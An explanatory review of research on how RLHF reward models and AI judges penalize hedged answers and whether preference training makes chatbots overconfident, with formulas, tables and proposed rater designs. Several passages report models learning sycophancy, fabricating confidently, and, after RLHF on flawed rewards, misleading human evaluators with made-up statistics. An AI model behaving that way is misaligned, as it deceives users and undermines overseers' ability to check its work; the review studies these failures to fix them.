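Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(reward of A − reward of B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, and a gap of 1 gives 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize this loss, averaged over all the rated pairs:

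loss = −log σ(reward of chosen answer − reward of rejected answer)

Suppose that raters choose an unhedged answer over a hedged one 55 times out of 100, and that the answers differ in nothing else. If the reward model scores unhedged answers higher by d, its average loss is

−0.55 × log σ(d) − 0.45 × log σ(−d)

The loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.55, which makes d = ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20. This step turns the lean into a difference in score without magnifying or reducing it.

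Hiring more raters wouldn't remove a preference for confidence that they share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain why in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a paper about how stressful working conditions might affect ratings. Random errors tend to cancel out as the dataset grows, but a shared lean remains, even if the raters work independently. With a million ratings instead of a thousand, the reward model would only estimate the 55% more precisely.

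A few raters' strong reactions can outweigh a mild preference shared by many. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze how reward models learn to favour answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief. They show that this depends on the average of the raters' log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of preferring one answer), not on how often each kind of answer wins.

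For confidence, this means that the errors raters catch could matter a lot. Suppose raters prefer the unhedged answer 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten. In the tenth pair, the unhedged answer contains an obvious blunder, and they prefer the hedged one 99 to 1. Unhedged answers win 54% of the time overall, but their average reward is about 0.09 lower than that of hedged answers. The reward is lower only if the reward model can distinguish the pairs with blunders from the others. If it can't, it can learn only that unhedged answers win 54% of the time.

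### How training multiplies the gap

In the reinforcement learning step, developers want higher rewards without letting the chatbot drift too far from the model they started with. A common way to balance the two is to maximize

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

The KL divergence measures how far the chatbot's probabilities for its possible answers have moved, and β sets the price of moving them. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof of the best solution. The new probability of each answer is proportional to

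old probability × e^(reward / β)

Dividing this expression for an unhedged answer by the one for a hedged answer gives the odds between them:

new odds = old odds × e^(gap in reward / β)

With a reward gap of 0.20 and β = 0.05, the odds of an unhedged answer grow about 55-fold. A model that initially hedged half its answers would end up leaving about 98% unhedged, although raters preferred unhedged answers only 55% of the time.

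Because the gap is the logarithm of the raters' odds, the multiplier is (55 / 45)^(1/β). In other words, training raises the raters' odds to the power of 1/β:

| β | Odds of an unhedged answer multiply by | Share unhedged, from an even start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% |

Several assumptions make the last row extreme. The first is that training reaches the exact optimum, which in practice it only approximates. The second is that hedging affects the reward in the same way for every question, and the third is that hedged answers are otherwise no better or worse than unhedged ones. If careful answers tend to be both hedged and accurate, a reward for accuracy would offset some of the penalty for hedging.

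The result also depends on how strongly raters prefer plain texts. Zhou and colleagues report that raters chose plain texts "9% more often" than hedged ones. If that means nine percentage points, the split is close to 55 to 45, and a β of 0.05 would give 98% unhedged answers. If it means 1.09 times as often, the split is about 52 to 48, and the same β would give 85%.

A β of 0.05 would magnify every other preference as well. If one answer scored a full point higher than another, for any reason, the ratio of its probability to the other's would be multiplied by e^20, or nearly 500 million. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes this problem for rewards that depend on whether an answer is valid. As β shrinks, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs staying close to the starting model, and training tends to push the model towards repeating a few answers. A usable chatbot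 can't have gone that far, so the 98% is best read as the formula's theoretical limit.

The direction of the change is more dependable than its size. Shapira and colleagues tested the direction for one behaviour, agreeing with users' mistakes. For each prompt containing a false belief, they had public reward models score 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N. As the number of answers to choose from grew, the chosen answer endorsed the false belief more often on prompts where endorsements had scored higher, and less often on the others.

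Best-of-N can magnify even a tiny reward advantage for unhedged answers. If half of a model's answers contain a hedge and the answers differ in no other way, the best of four will be unhedged 94% of the time (1 − 0.5^4), whether the advantage is 2 points or 0.01. When answers also differ in quality, a tiny advantage matters much less, because it changes which answer is chosen only when the top answers have nearly equal rewards.

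### What real reward models prefer

Zhou and colleagues tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, whose training data they had also searched. They asked it to score replies to questions about capital cities, using 30 common phrasings. The table compares the average scores with how often people relied on the same kinds of reply in the Marvin trivia game:

| Reply | People relied on it | Reward score |
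|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 86% | 4.03 |
| Certainty marker | 89% | 0.82 |
| Hedge | 10% | −1.86 |

The reward model scored plain statements more than three points higher than certainty markers, so it didn't simply reproduce people's trust. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.9-point gap between plain statements and hedges would mean that raters preferred the plain statement about 360 to 1, but the preference in the training data was far weaker.

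The test's design probably explains some of the difference. The replies stopped before naming a capital city, as in "I think it's". Some of the hedges, such as "I'm confused, maybe it's", read like failures to answer, so their low scores may partly reflect unhelpfulness.

Leng and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the stated confidence of each answer. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models in which one answer of each pair is known to be better. They added a line to each answer giving its confidence as a random number, either from 7 to 10 or from 0 to 3, and included a prompt that explained the scale. The reward models consistently preferred the high-confidence version of an answer, whether it was the better or the worse of the pair. When the worse answer had the high number and the better answer had the low one, the models preferred the worse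 answer much more often than they did without the numbers.

The two versions were otherwise identical, so better content can't explain the preference. But Leng and colleagues note that the usual training data rarely contain confidence scores like these. A reward model might favour a high number because it resembles a good grade, even if it has no broader preference for confident language.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested wording that chatbots really use. They gave five reward models the same answers, presented either as "The answer is..." or with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front. The questions came from four benchmarks covering school mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. One of the models, Skywork-Llama-8B, ranked first on RewardBench2, the successor to RewardBench. Another was the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues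 had tested, called DeBERTa here after its base model.

The middle column of this table averages the results of the four benchmarks equally:

| Reward model | Preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the right answer was hedged |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 22.6 points |
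| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 27.1 points |

All five models generally preferred a plain wrong answer to a hedged version of the same answer. The one exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on a benchmark of plausible-sounding answers, where it preferred the hedged version 63% of the time.

The middle column reveals little about how strong the preference is. A reward model gives each answer a fixed score, so even if it scored plain wording just 0.01 higher, it would choose the plain version of two otherwise identical answers every time. The loss of accuracy is more informative, because accuracy falls only when the penalty for hedging outweighs the credit for being right. This happened often enough to reduce accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged right answer above a plain wrong one only 46% of the time, and only 27% of the time on the mathematics questions.

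The result for DeBERTa suggests that Zhou and colleagues' test exaggerated its bias against hedges. When the replies contained answers, DeBERTa scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher about a third of the time. Its accuracy also fell the least, but it was already close to chance on these questions and so had little room to fall.

Length might explain part of the penalty. The hedge adds seven words to a very short answer, and Fein and colleagues found in a separate test that the four newer models gave wordy answers lower scores. DeBERTa, which gave wordy answers higher scores, had the smallest penalty for hedging. A test with a neutral opening of the same length would separate the effect of length from the effect of hedging.

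Failure to identify the right answer is a less convincing explanation. If a reward model ranks a wrong answer highest, it makes sense for the model to prefer the plain version of that answer. Fein and colleagues therefore separated the questions on which each model ranked the right answer highest from those on which it didn't. Skywork-Llama-8B's preference for plain wording hardly depended on this ranking. It preferred the plain version of the right answer 93% to 100% of the time in the first group, depending on the benchmark, and 87% to 100% of the time in the second.

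The reward models did somewhat better with explicit confidence levels. Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the right answers and recorded which level each model scored highest. The correlation between that level and whether the model had ranked the right answer first was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B and about zero for DeBERTa, with the others in between. At least some reward models can therefore connect stated confidence with correctness, though only loosely.

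### How should a reward model rank hedged answers?

Fein and colleagues propose that a reward model capable of judging the question should rank four kinds of answer in this order:

1. right and plain
2. right and hedged
3. wrong and hedged
4. wrong and plain

The Brier score also ranks a hedged right answer below a plain right one. If a plain answer counts as 95% confidence and a hedged one as 60%, a plain right answer scores 0.0025, a hedged right answer 0.16, a hedged wrong answer 0.36 and a plain wrong answer 0.9025, where lower is better. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a training reward based on the Brier score, which likewise penalizes right answers given with low confidence and wrong answers given with high confidence. This ranking can still be fair to a chatbot that admits it is unsure, because hedging worsens its score a little when the answer is right and improves it by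 more when the answer is wrong.

The order alone isn't enough to encourage honesty, though, because the incentive depends on the distances between the rewards. When the reward model can always tell right from wrong, the earlier formula simplifies, and confidence pays if p is above l / (g + l). Here g is what a plain right answer gains over a hedged one, and l is what a plain wrong answer loses. These three sets of rewards all follow the ideal ranking:

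| Right, plain | Right, hedged | Wrong, hedged | Wrong, plain | Confidence pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 | 1 | 0 | 91% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1 | 0 | 34% |

With the last set of rewards, a chatbot would earn the most by sounding sure of an answer that is wrong three times out of five. A developer who wants the chatbot to state answers plainly only when it is at least 80% sure would need to make l four times as large as g. The ideal ranking is a reasonable minimum, but a reward model could satisfy it and still encourage overconfidence.

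The ranking also applies only when the reward model can tell whether the answer is right. When it can't, the best it can do is estimate the chance that the answer is right and prefer the plain version if that chance is high enough. This may justify some of the preference for plain wrong answers, but probably not most of it. Going by the figures above, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the right answer roughly 73% of the time when neither answer contained a hedge, so it was mistaken about perhaps a quarter of the pairs. Yet it preferred the plain version of a wrong answer about 95% of the time.

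The five reward models mostly fail to meet even the minimum. They usually score plain wording higher than hedged wording, whether the answer is right or wrong. A chatbot trained only to maximize such scores would do best by hardly ever hedging, however unsure it was. A rater who almost never finds out the truth creates the same incentive.

### Do AI judges share the bias?

Developers also use language models as judges, both to compare chatbots and to produce preference data in place of human raters. Replacing human raters wouldn't remove the bias toward confidence if AI judges also score hedged answers lower. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five AI judges with the EMBER benchmark, which adds hedges or certainty markers to answers without changing whether they are right.

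In one task, the judge saw a question, a reference answer and a chatbot's answer, and decided whether the chatbot was right. In the other, it saw a right and a wrong answer without a reference and had to choose the right one. The table shows how often the judges accepted right answers written by GPT-4 in the first task, and how often they chose correctly in the second:

| Judge | Accepted, plain | Accepted, certainty marker | Accepted, hedged | Chose correctly, both plain | Chose correctly, right answer hedged |
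|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

Most judges favoured plain statements most, statements with certainty markers slightly less and hedged statements least, the same order as in Zhou and colleagues' reward scores. GPT-4-turbo was a partial exception, since it accepted hedged correct answers slightly more often than plain ones. Larger models were generally less affected, but GPT-4o still rejected many more correct answers when they contained a hedge, even though it had the reference answer.

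People did much better on the same task. The researchers gave 100 of the questions, with reference answers, to nine human judges, three for each type of wording. Their accuracy was 87.3% for both plain answers and answers with certainty markers, and 87.0% for hedged ones. This fits the finding that advisors' confidence matters less when people can see who is right. It also suggests that giving raters an answer key could help people more than it helps some AI judges. It doesn't show that people like hedged answers as much as the others, because the judges assessed only whether the answers were correct.

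The bias can also reverse a judge's ranking of two chatbots. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time. When the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, its win rate fell to 22.8%. But they added the hedges regardless of how likely the answers were to be right, so the test doesn't show how a chatbot that hedged only its doubtful answers would fare.

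These judges are now old, but *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested newer ones for 12 biases, one of which concerns assertive wording. It found that even strong judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the same Skywork-Llama-8B that Fein and colleagues tested, were highly susceptible to several of these biases. That finding covers the biases as a group, so it is only indirect evidence about confidence.

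How much assertive wording sways an AI judge depends heavily on the judging method. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) measured how far verdicts moved towards an answer when it was worded more assertively. The probability of the favoured verdict shifted by about 4 to 11 percentage points with the standard method, at most 2 with the most resistant method, and 8 to 14 with the most susceptible. Assertive wording also affected the judges' explanations, even when the verdict stayed the same. An explanation that praises an answer's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that tone didn't influence the judge.

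Some tests of confidence bias may miss the penalty for hedging. In an example from *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), the right answer states plainly that nothing in particular happens to hair and nails after death, while the wrong answer calls it "an indisputable fact" that they keep growing. A judge that penalises both certainty markers and hedges, as most of the EMBER judges did, could easily pass this test but might still reject the right answer if it began with "I'm not sure, but".

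## Does preference training make models overconfident?

If reward models score hedged answers lower, chatbots trained on those scores should sound surer than before. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) goes further and argues that confident fabrication is a structural consequence of RLHF. One of his examples is a chatbot that gave the current time in Tokyo to the minute, then admitted when challenged that it had no access to real-time data. This shows that chatbots make things up with confidence, but it doesn't show which stage of training is responsible. Researchers investigate that by comparing models before and after preference training.

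These comparisons measure confidence in three ways. Some use token probabilities, which the model computes for each piece of its answer, some ask the model to state its confidence, and some count the hedges and certainty markers in its wording. These measures can give different results for the same answer. DeVilling imagines a model that has 60% confidence in its answer about the invention of the steam engine but writes the answer as a flat statement. Readers would think the model was sure even if its probabilities were perfectly calibrated.

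### Three early comparisons

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) plots GPT-4's token probabilities against its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions. The two matched closely before post-training, which covers everything after the initial training on text, but much less closely afterwards, even though post-training made GPT-4 more accurate on questions about common misconceptions.

GPT-4's post-training included RLHF, supervised fine-tuning, and extra rewards for handling dangerous requests correctly. The plots don't show which step worsened its calibration, or whether it sounded more confident to users.

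Zhou and colleagues compared the wording of three models from the GPT-3 family: a base model, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with RLHF. When asked to express their certainty on exam questions, the first two used more hedges than certainty markers, while the RLHF model did the opposite. Llama 2 showed a similar reversal between its base and chat versions, although its smallest chat model still used more hedges.

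The reversal is in the direction that the same researchers' rating data would predict, since raters chose hedged texts 8% less often than texts with certainty markers. Raters also slightly preferred plain statements to certainty markers, but the prompts discouraged plain statements by asking for an expression of certainty.

Leng and colleagues had two pairs of public models answer common-sense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. One pair showed the effect of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and the other showed the effect of DPO. The models' ratings were spread across the scale before preference training, but most were near the top afterwards.

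The researchers then ran PPO themselves on two fine-tuned models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Across six tests, PPO generally made the models more accurate, but their stated confidence became less calibrated and less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. This is the best of the early evidence because the researchers controlled the training and knew exactly what they had added to the starting model.

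### Which stage of training is responsible?

Newer models show the same pattern, but part of the problem appears before preference training. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and chat versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They tested the chat versions with and without the chat format, the markup that separates a user's messages from the assistant's. Averaging the six models equally gives these ECEs:

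| | Token probability | Stated percentage | Stated in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Chat model without chat format | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Chat model with chat format | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

The base models' token probabilities were well calibrated, and post-training more than tripled their calibration error. But when the models had to state their confidence, the base models' error was already about two thirds as large as the chat models'. Ratings can't have caused that part of the error, because nobody had yet rated the base models' answers.

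Base models have not been trained to follow requests, so the confidence figures they state may mean little. The researchers also asked about all four options for each question, including the three wrong ones, so the error in stated confidence partly reflects a tendency to endorse whatever answer the prompt contains.

These chat models had gone through several kinds of post-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate preference training. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) separated two of the stages by comparing a base Mistral 7B with one version that had supervised fine-tuning and another that had both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

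Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked five pairs of base and chat models 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. The base models gave between 38 and 104 such answers each. The chat models gave between 560 and 2,061 each, 10 to 35 times as many as their base models.

The size of that increase is a little misleading, because the chat models gave high probabilities to many more answers, including right ones. The share of these high-probability answers that were right is more informative. The researchers' counts imply that it was 96% to 97% for the base models and 74% to 89% for the chat models. By this measure, the base models were about as reliable as their probabilities implied, and the chat models were clearly overconfident.

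Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, rather than to the chat format. Their own counts don't support this well. For three pairs, they tested the chat model without the chat format. The increase in confident errors was 51% as large as with it for Mistral 7B, 34% for Qwen3 8B and 15% for Llama 3 8B.

In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' test, by contrast, the format added little to the error in token probabilities. This may be because their models only had to choose a letter, while the models in the larger test wrote out their answers, which leaves more room for the format to change the wording.

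### Do people accept more wrong answers?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people accept more wrong answers from a model after RLHF. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then judged the models' outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

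The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One learned from people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena preferences. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, to imitate evaluators who check only simple cases. RLHF barely improved correctness, but evaluators approved more outputs and accepted more of the wrong ones:

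| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41% | 65% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 47% | 70% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 30% | 48% |

The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the rise isn't due to a change in which questions it missed. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both cases and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

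This is strong evidence that training on an imperfect reward can make errors harder to catch, but not much evidence about whether it makes models sound more confident. Wen and colleagues recorded how confident the evaluators were, not how confident the model sounded. In one of their examples, the model's answer begins with "I think" both before and after RLHF. The later version adds made-up statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. Other answers became more consistent and the programs became harder to read, and none of these changes requires the model to sound more confident.

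The programming result doesn't depend on a preference for confidence, because the reward came from tests rather than ratings. It is better evidence that a model can gain from looking right when nobody checks carefully, a related problem discussed in the last section.

The researchers also repeated the training with a reward for correct outputs. Correctness improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. The main cause was therefore the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

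Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, found a similar change at the DPO stage, using AI models as raters. They looked at wrong answers to school maths problems that a rater had accepted without seeing an explanation. Once raters saw the explanation, they rejected 72% of these answers from the supervised fine-tuned version of a model called Tülu 3.1, but only 60% from the DPO version. The researchers suggest that DPO made the explanations more fluent and so removed clues to the errors. But the two versions made different errors, and those that remained after more training may simply have been harder to spot.

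### How overconfident are recent models?

Whether models are overconfident depends heavily on how hard the questions are. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models six sets of questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on logic puzzles, but all except the smallest model were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

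The researchers had models predict a person's age at death from their sex and current age, a task chosen to vary difficulty and nothing else. The models also stated the chance that each prediction was within a certain number of years, and the researchers calculated the true chance from life tables. On average, the models gave a 34% chance of being within one year, when the true chance was 10%, and an 81% chance of being within 20 years, when the true chance was 92%.

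People also tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It can arise without any preference for sounding sure. If confidence follows accuracy only loosely, it won't fall far enough on hard questions or rise far enough on easy ones. A preference for confident answers should raise confidence on easy questions as well, so it can't explain the underconfidence there, though it could still raise average confidence.

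The five models marketed as reasoning models did much better at this task. Their average confidence was 53.5%, close to the true chance of 54.2%, while the other six averaged 66.5% confidence against a true chance of 52.8%. The newest models in the study were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and all three now have successors.

Tests of some later models still found large calibration errors. Dai and Wang found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were overconfident at the confidence level each used most. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports ECEs of 0.33 and 0.62 for GPT-5-mini's stated confidence on two text-rating tasks.

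Models also express more confidence in an answer when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answers either as their own earlier replies or as part of the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher in the first case, depending on how the researchers asked. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points.

The researchers suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. In this experiment it wasn't evidence, because the researchers had written each of the four options into the model's replies in turn. Preference training may have taught chatbots to stand by their answers, but the researchers didn't test for this bias before and after that training. Users can reduce the bias by presenting the model's answer as their own when they ask how likely it is to be right.

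### Could models be imitating confident text?

Models might sound sure because the text they learned from does. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why the initial training doesn't encourage overconfident token probabilities. That training penalizes a model more when it gives less probability to the real text. If a model systematically gave too much probability to its more likely statements, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the penalty, so training tends to correct the error.

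A model with calibrated probabilities can still produce text that sounds too sure. Suppose a base model gives one date a 5% chance of being someone's birthday and spreads the rest over other dates. It may answer with a single date and no hedge. Kalai and colleagues show that wrong answers are hard to avoid for facts that follow no pattern. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

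The evidence on imitation is mixed. Zhou and colleagues' base models hedged more than they expressed certainty, which is evidence against it, but the base models' poorly calibrated stated confidence is evidence for it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence is concentrated on a few values and remains so during reinforcement learning, even when the reward penalizes miscalibration. When the models first had supervised fine-tuning on a balanced range of confidence levels, calibration improved with all five training methods tested. Some of the miscalibration therefore seems to arise before reinforcement learning begins.

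Researchers could test whether overconfidence comes from imitation or inherited preference by varying how often the supervised fine-tuning examples contain hedges while keeping the ratings the same. If imitation is the main cause, the models' confidence should depend mostly on the examples.

### Could tests that reward guessing be the cause?

Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know." If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Developers who want high scores therefore have a reason to train models that guess.

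Their proposed fix is to tell models in the question that wrong answers lose t / (1 − t) points, where t is the confidence required to answer. For an answer with a chance p of being right, the expected score is then

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would cost nine points.

The argument rests on theory and a survey of benchmarks, not on an experiment that trained models with different scoring rules. It also explains guessing better than confident wording. A benchmark that checks only the final answer gives full marks to "I'm not sure, but I think it's Paris" if Paris is right, whereas raters may mark it down for the hedge. Benchmarks should therefore push models to decline fewer questions, while ratings should also push them to remove hedges from their answers.

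Zhou et al. and Leng et al. found changes in how models expressed confidence in their answers, which fits inherited preference better. The distinction is less clear when an AI judge grades the answers, since GPT-4o rejected many correct answers once they contained a hedge.

### Could right-or-wrong rewards be the cause?

Training often rewards reasoning models just for reaching the right answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. This could encourage overconfidence in newer models, but it can't explain the overconfidence in Leng and colleagues' PPO-trained models, because their rewards came from a reward model. The reasoning models also did well on the life-expectancy task, which is evidence against rewards for right answers as a general explanation, though those models differed from the others in many ways.

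Measuring a model's confidence only once may not be enough to show how training affects it. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that the effect depends on when researchers measure confidence during the reasoning. Of the training methods compared, reinforcement learning gave the most useful confidence signal once the reasoning was complete, while supervised fine-tuning was particularly useful for deciding when to stop early. The clearest test would be to measure the same model's confidence immediately before and after training on right-or-wrong rewards, with no human ratings in between.

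### Could training simply sharpen probabilities?

Preference training might make models overconfident whatever raters like, by making likely answers still likelier. DPO is open to this problem because of how it learns from each pair of answers. Its loss for a pair is

−log σ(margin)

where the margin measures how far training has moved the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so there is no point at which the model has learned enough from the pair. If raters split 55 to 45 on the same pair, the opposing votes would limit the margin. But a dataset may contain only one vote on each pair, and then nothing in the loss does so.

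Huang and colleagues tested a version of DPO that limits the margin when the model is uncertain. After several passes through the training data, it produced up to 35% fewer confident errors than ordinary DPO. Changing the training objective therefore reduced overconfidence even though raters' preferences stayed the same.

However, DPO may not sharpen all of a model's probabilities equally. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) tried to correct a DPO-trained Llama 3.1 8B with temperature scaling, which flattens all of a model's probabilities by the same factor. ECE fell from 0.195 to 0.113. If the sharpening had been uniform, the right factor should have removed most of the error.

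A base model can also help correct a post-trained model's overconfidence. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a much smaller base model as a guide to reduce GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) from 21% to 7%.

Sharpening explains extreme token probabilities well, but it explains high stated confidence less fully. If a model most often said "7 out of 10" before training, sharpening alone would make it say 7 even more often. A rise in the most common number from 7 to 9 would need another explanation, such as a reward for confidence. Researchers could test for sharpening by training a model on ratings that favour hedged and plain answers equally. If its calibration still got worse, sharpening would be a likely cause.

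### Experiments that changed only the reward

The strongest test of inherited preference would train two copies of the same model on ratings that differ only in their bias towards confidence, and Leng and colleagues came close to this. They ran PPO twice from the same starting model with the same kinds of prompts, some of which asked for a confidence rating. One run used an ordinary reward model, and the other used one with extra training to give higher scores to high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The second run produced better calibration.

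This is good evidence that a reward model's treatment of confidence affects the chatbot. It doesn't show that human raters caused the original bias, because the researchers didn't change the ratings and instead retrained the reward model on confidence scores they had added. The new reward model also rewarded calibration, so the experiment can't show how calibrated a chatbot would be if raters were neutral about confidence.

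None of these three experiments varied the raters' bias. Wen and colleagues compared flawed rewards with rewards for being right, and the two differ in much more than how they treat confidence. Huang and colleagues changed the training objective.

Researchers could test whether raters' preference for plain answers makes chatbots overconfident by collecting plain and hedged versions of the same answers and making two sets of preference data. In the first set, the plain version would win as often as it does with real raters. In the second, each version would win half the time. They could then train a reward model and a chatbot on each set and compare the chatbots' wording, stated confidence and token probabilities. Any difference between the chatbots would come from the raters' preference, and any overconfidence in the chatbot trained on the second set would need another explanation.

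## Can raters and reward models be made to reward calibration?

Developers can try to reduce whatever part of chatbots' overconfidence comes from ratings by changing how raters judge answers or by correcting the reward model trained on those ratings. Both approaches need some way to tell which answers are right, because sounding sure is a fault only when the answer doesn't justify it. The methods differ mostly in where that knowledge comes from.

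### Can human raters learn to ignore tone?

The easiest option is to warn raters about the bias. Written guidelines could tell them to give no credit for a confident tone unless they have checked the answer, and training could let them practise on pairs where the more confident answer is wrong. None of the rating studies described so far measured whether guidelines or training reduce the preference for confidence, and related results are discouraging. Hosking and colleagues told raters to judge facts regardless of the prompt, but the raters still marked irrelevant answers as less factual. Participants in Zonca and colleagues' second experiment knew how accurate and confident each advisor was, but still used the advice poorly.

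Guidelines also can't help a rater who has no idea whether an answer is right. More time, search tools and reference answers should help more, because they raise the chance that the rater finds out. The most encouraging evidence comes from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, in which nine human judges with reference answers were almost unaffected by hedges. But no comparison group judged the same answers without a reference, so the test doesn't show how much the reference helped. If a reference answer exists, a developer can also skip the rater and reward the chatbot for matching it.

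Experts can help where there is no reference answer, though they are expensive and far from infallible. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising attorneys evaluated AI-written work on 30 legal tasks. The researchers had designed versions at three levels of quality, and when the attorneys compared two versions, they chose the one meant to be better 67% of the time. The researchers value the attorneys' time at about $48,500, or roughly $16 per judgment, while Hosking and colleagues paid their raters 30 pence to score a pair. The attorneys' study didn't vary confidence, so it can't show whether experts are less swayed by it.

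Developers could also ask raters for separate scores, one for whether the answer is right and one for whether its confidence fits, but the same study suggests these scores may be unreliable. When the attorneys also scored the work against detailed checklists, the resulting rankings had an average correlation of only 0.15 with the intended order, compared with 0.91 for rankings based on direct choices. The checklists took more than twice as long. Yang and colleagues note that such scoring is prone to halo effects, in which an overall impression influences the score on each criterion. A rater impressed by a confident answer might well mark it as both correct and appropriately confident.

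A safer design would remove hedges and expressions of certainty from an answer before raters see it, and ask them to judge only whether it is right. A program would then compare the confidence of the original wording with their verdict, for example using the Brier score. This design is untested, and it would still fail whenever raters misjudged the facts.

### Would an "unsure" option help?

A rater who must choose between two answers they can't check may judge them by tone instead. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that survey answers change dramatically when people can say "I don't know", because many people otherwise give opinions they don't hold. An "unsure" button could likewise keep some raters' guesses out of the training data.

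The earlier formula for when confidence pays gives a sense of the possible benefit. Suppose raters find out whether an answer is right 25% of the time. Of the raters who don't find out, a share u press the button, and the developer discards their ratings. The bonus for unchecked confidence shrinks by the factor 1 − u. With the same rough values as before, the thresholds become:

| Raters who press the button when they can't tell | Confidence pays if the chance of being right is above |
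|---|---|
| 0% | 0%, so it always pays |
| 50% | 11% |
| 80% | 53% |
| 100% | 81% |

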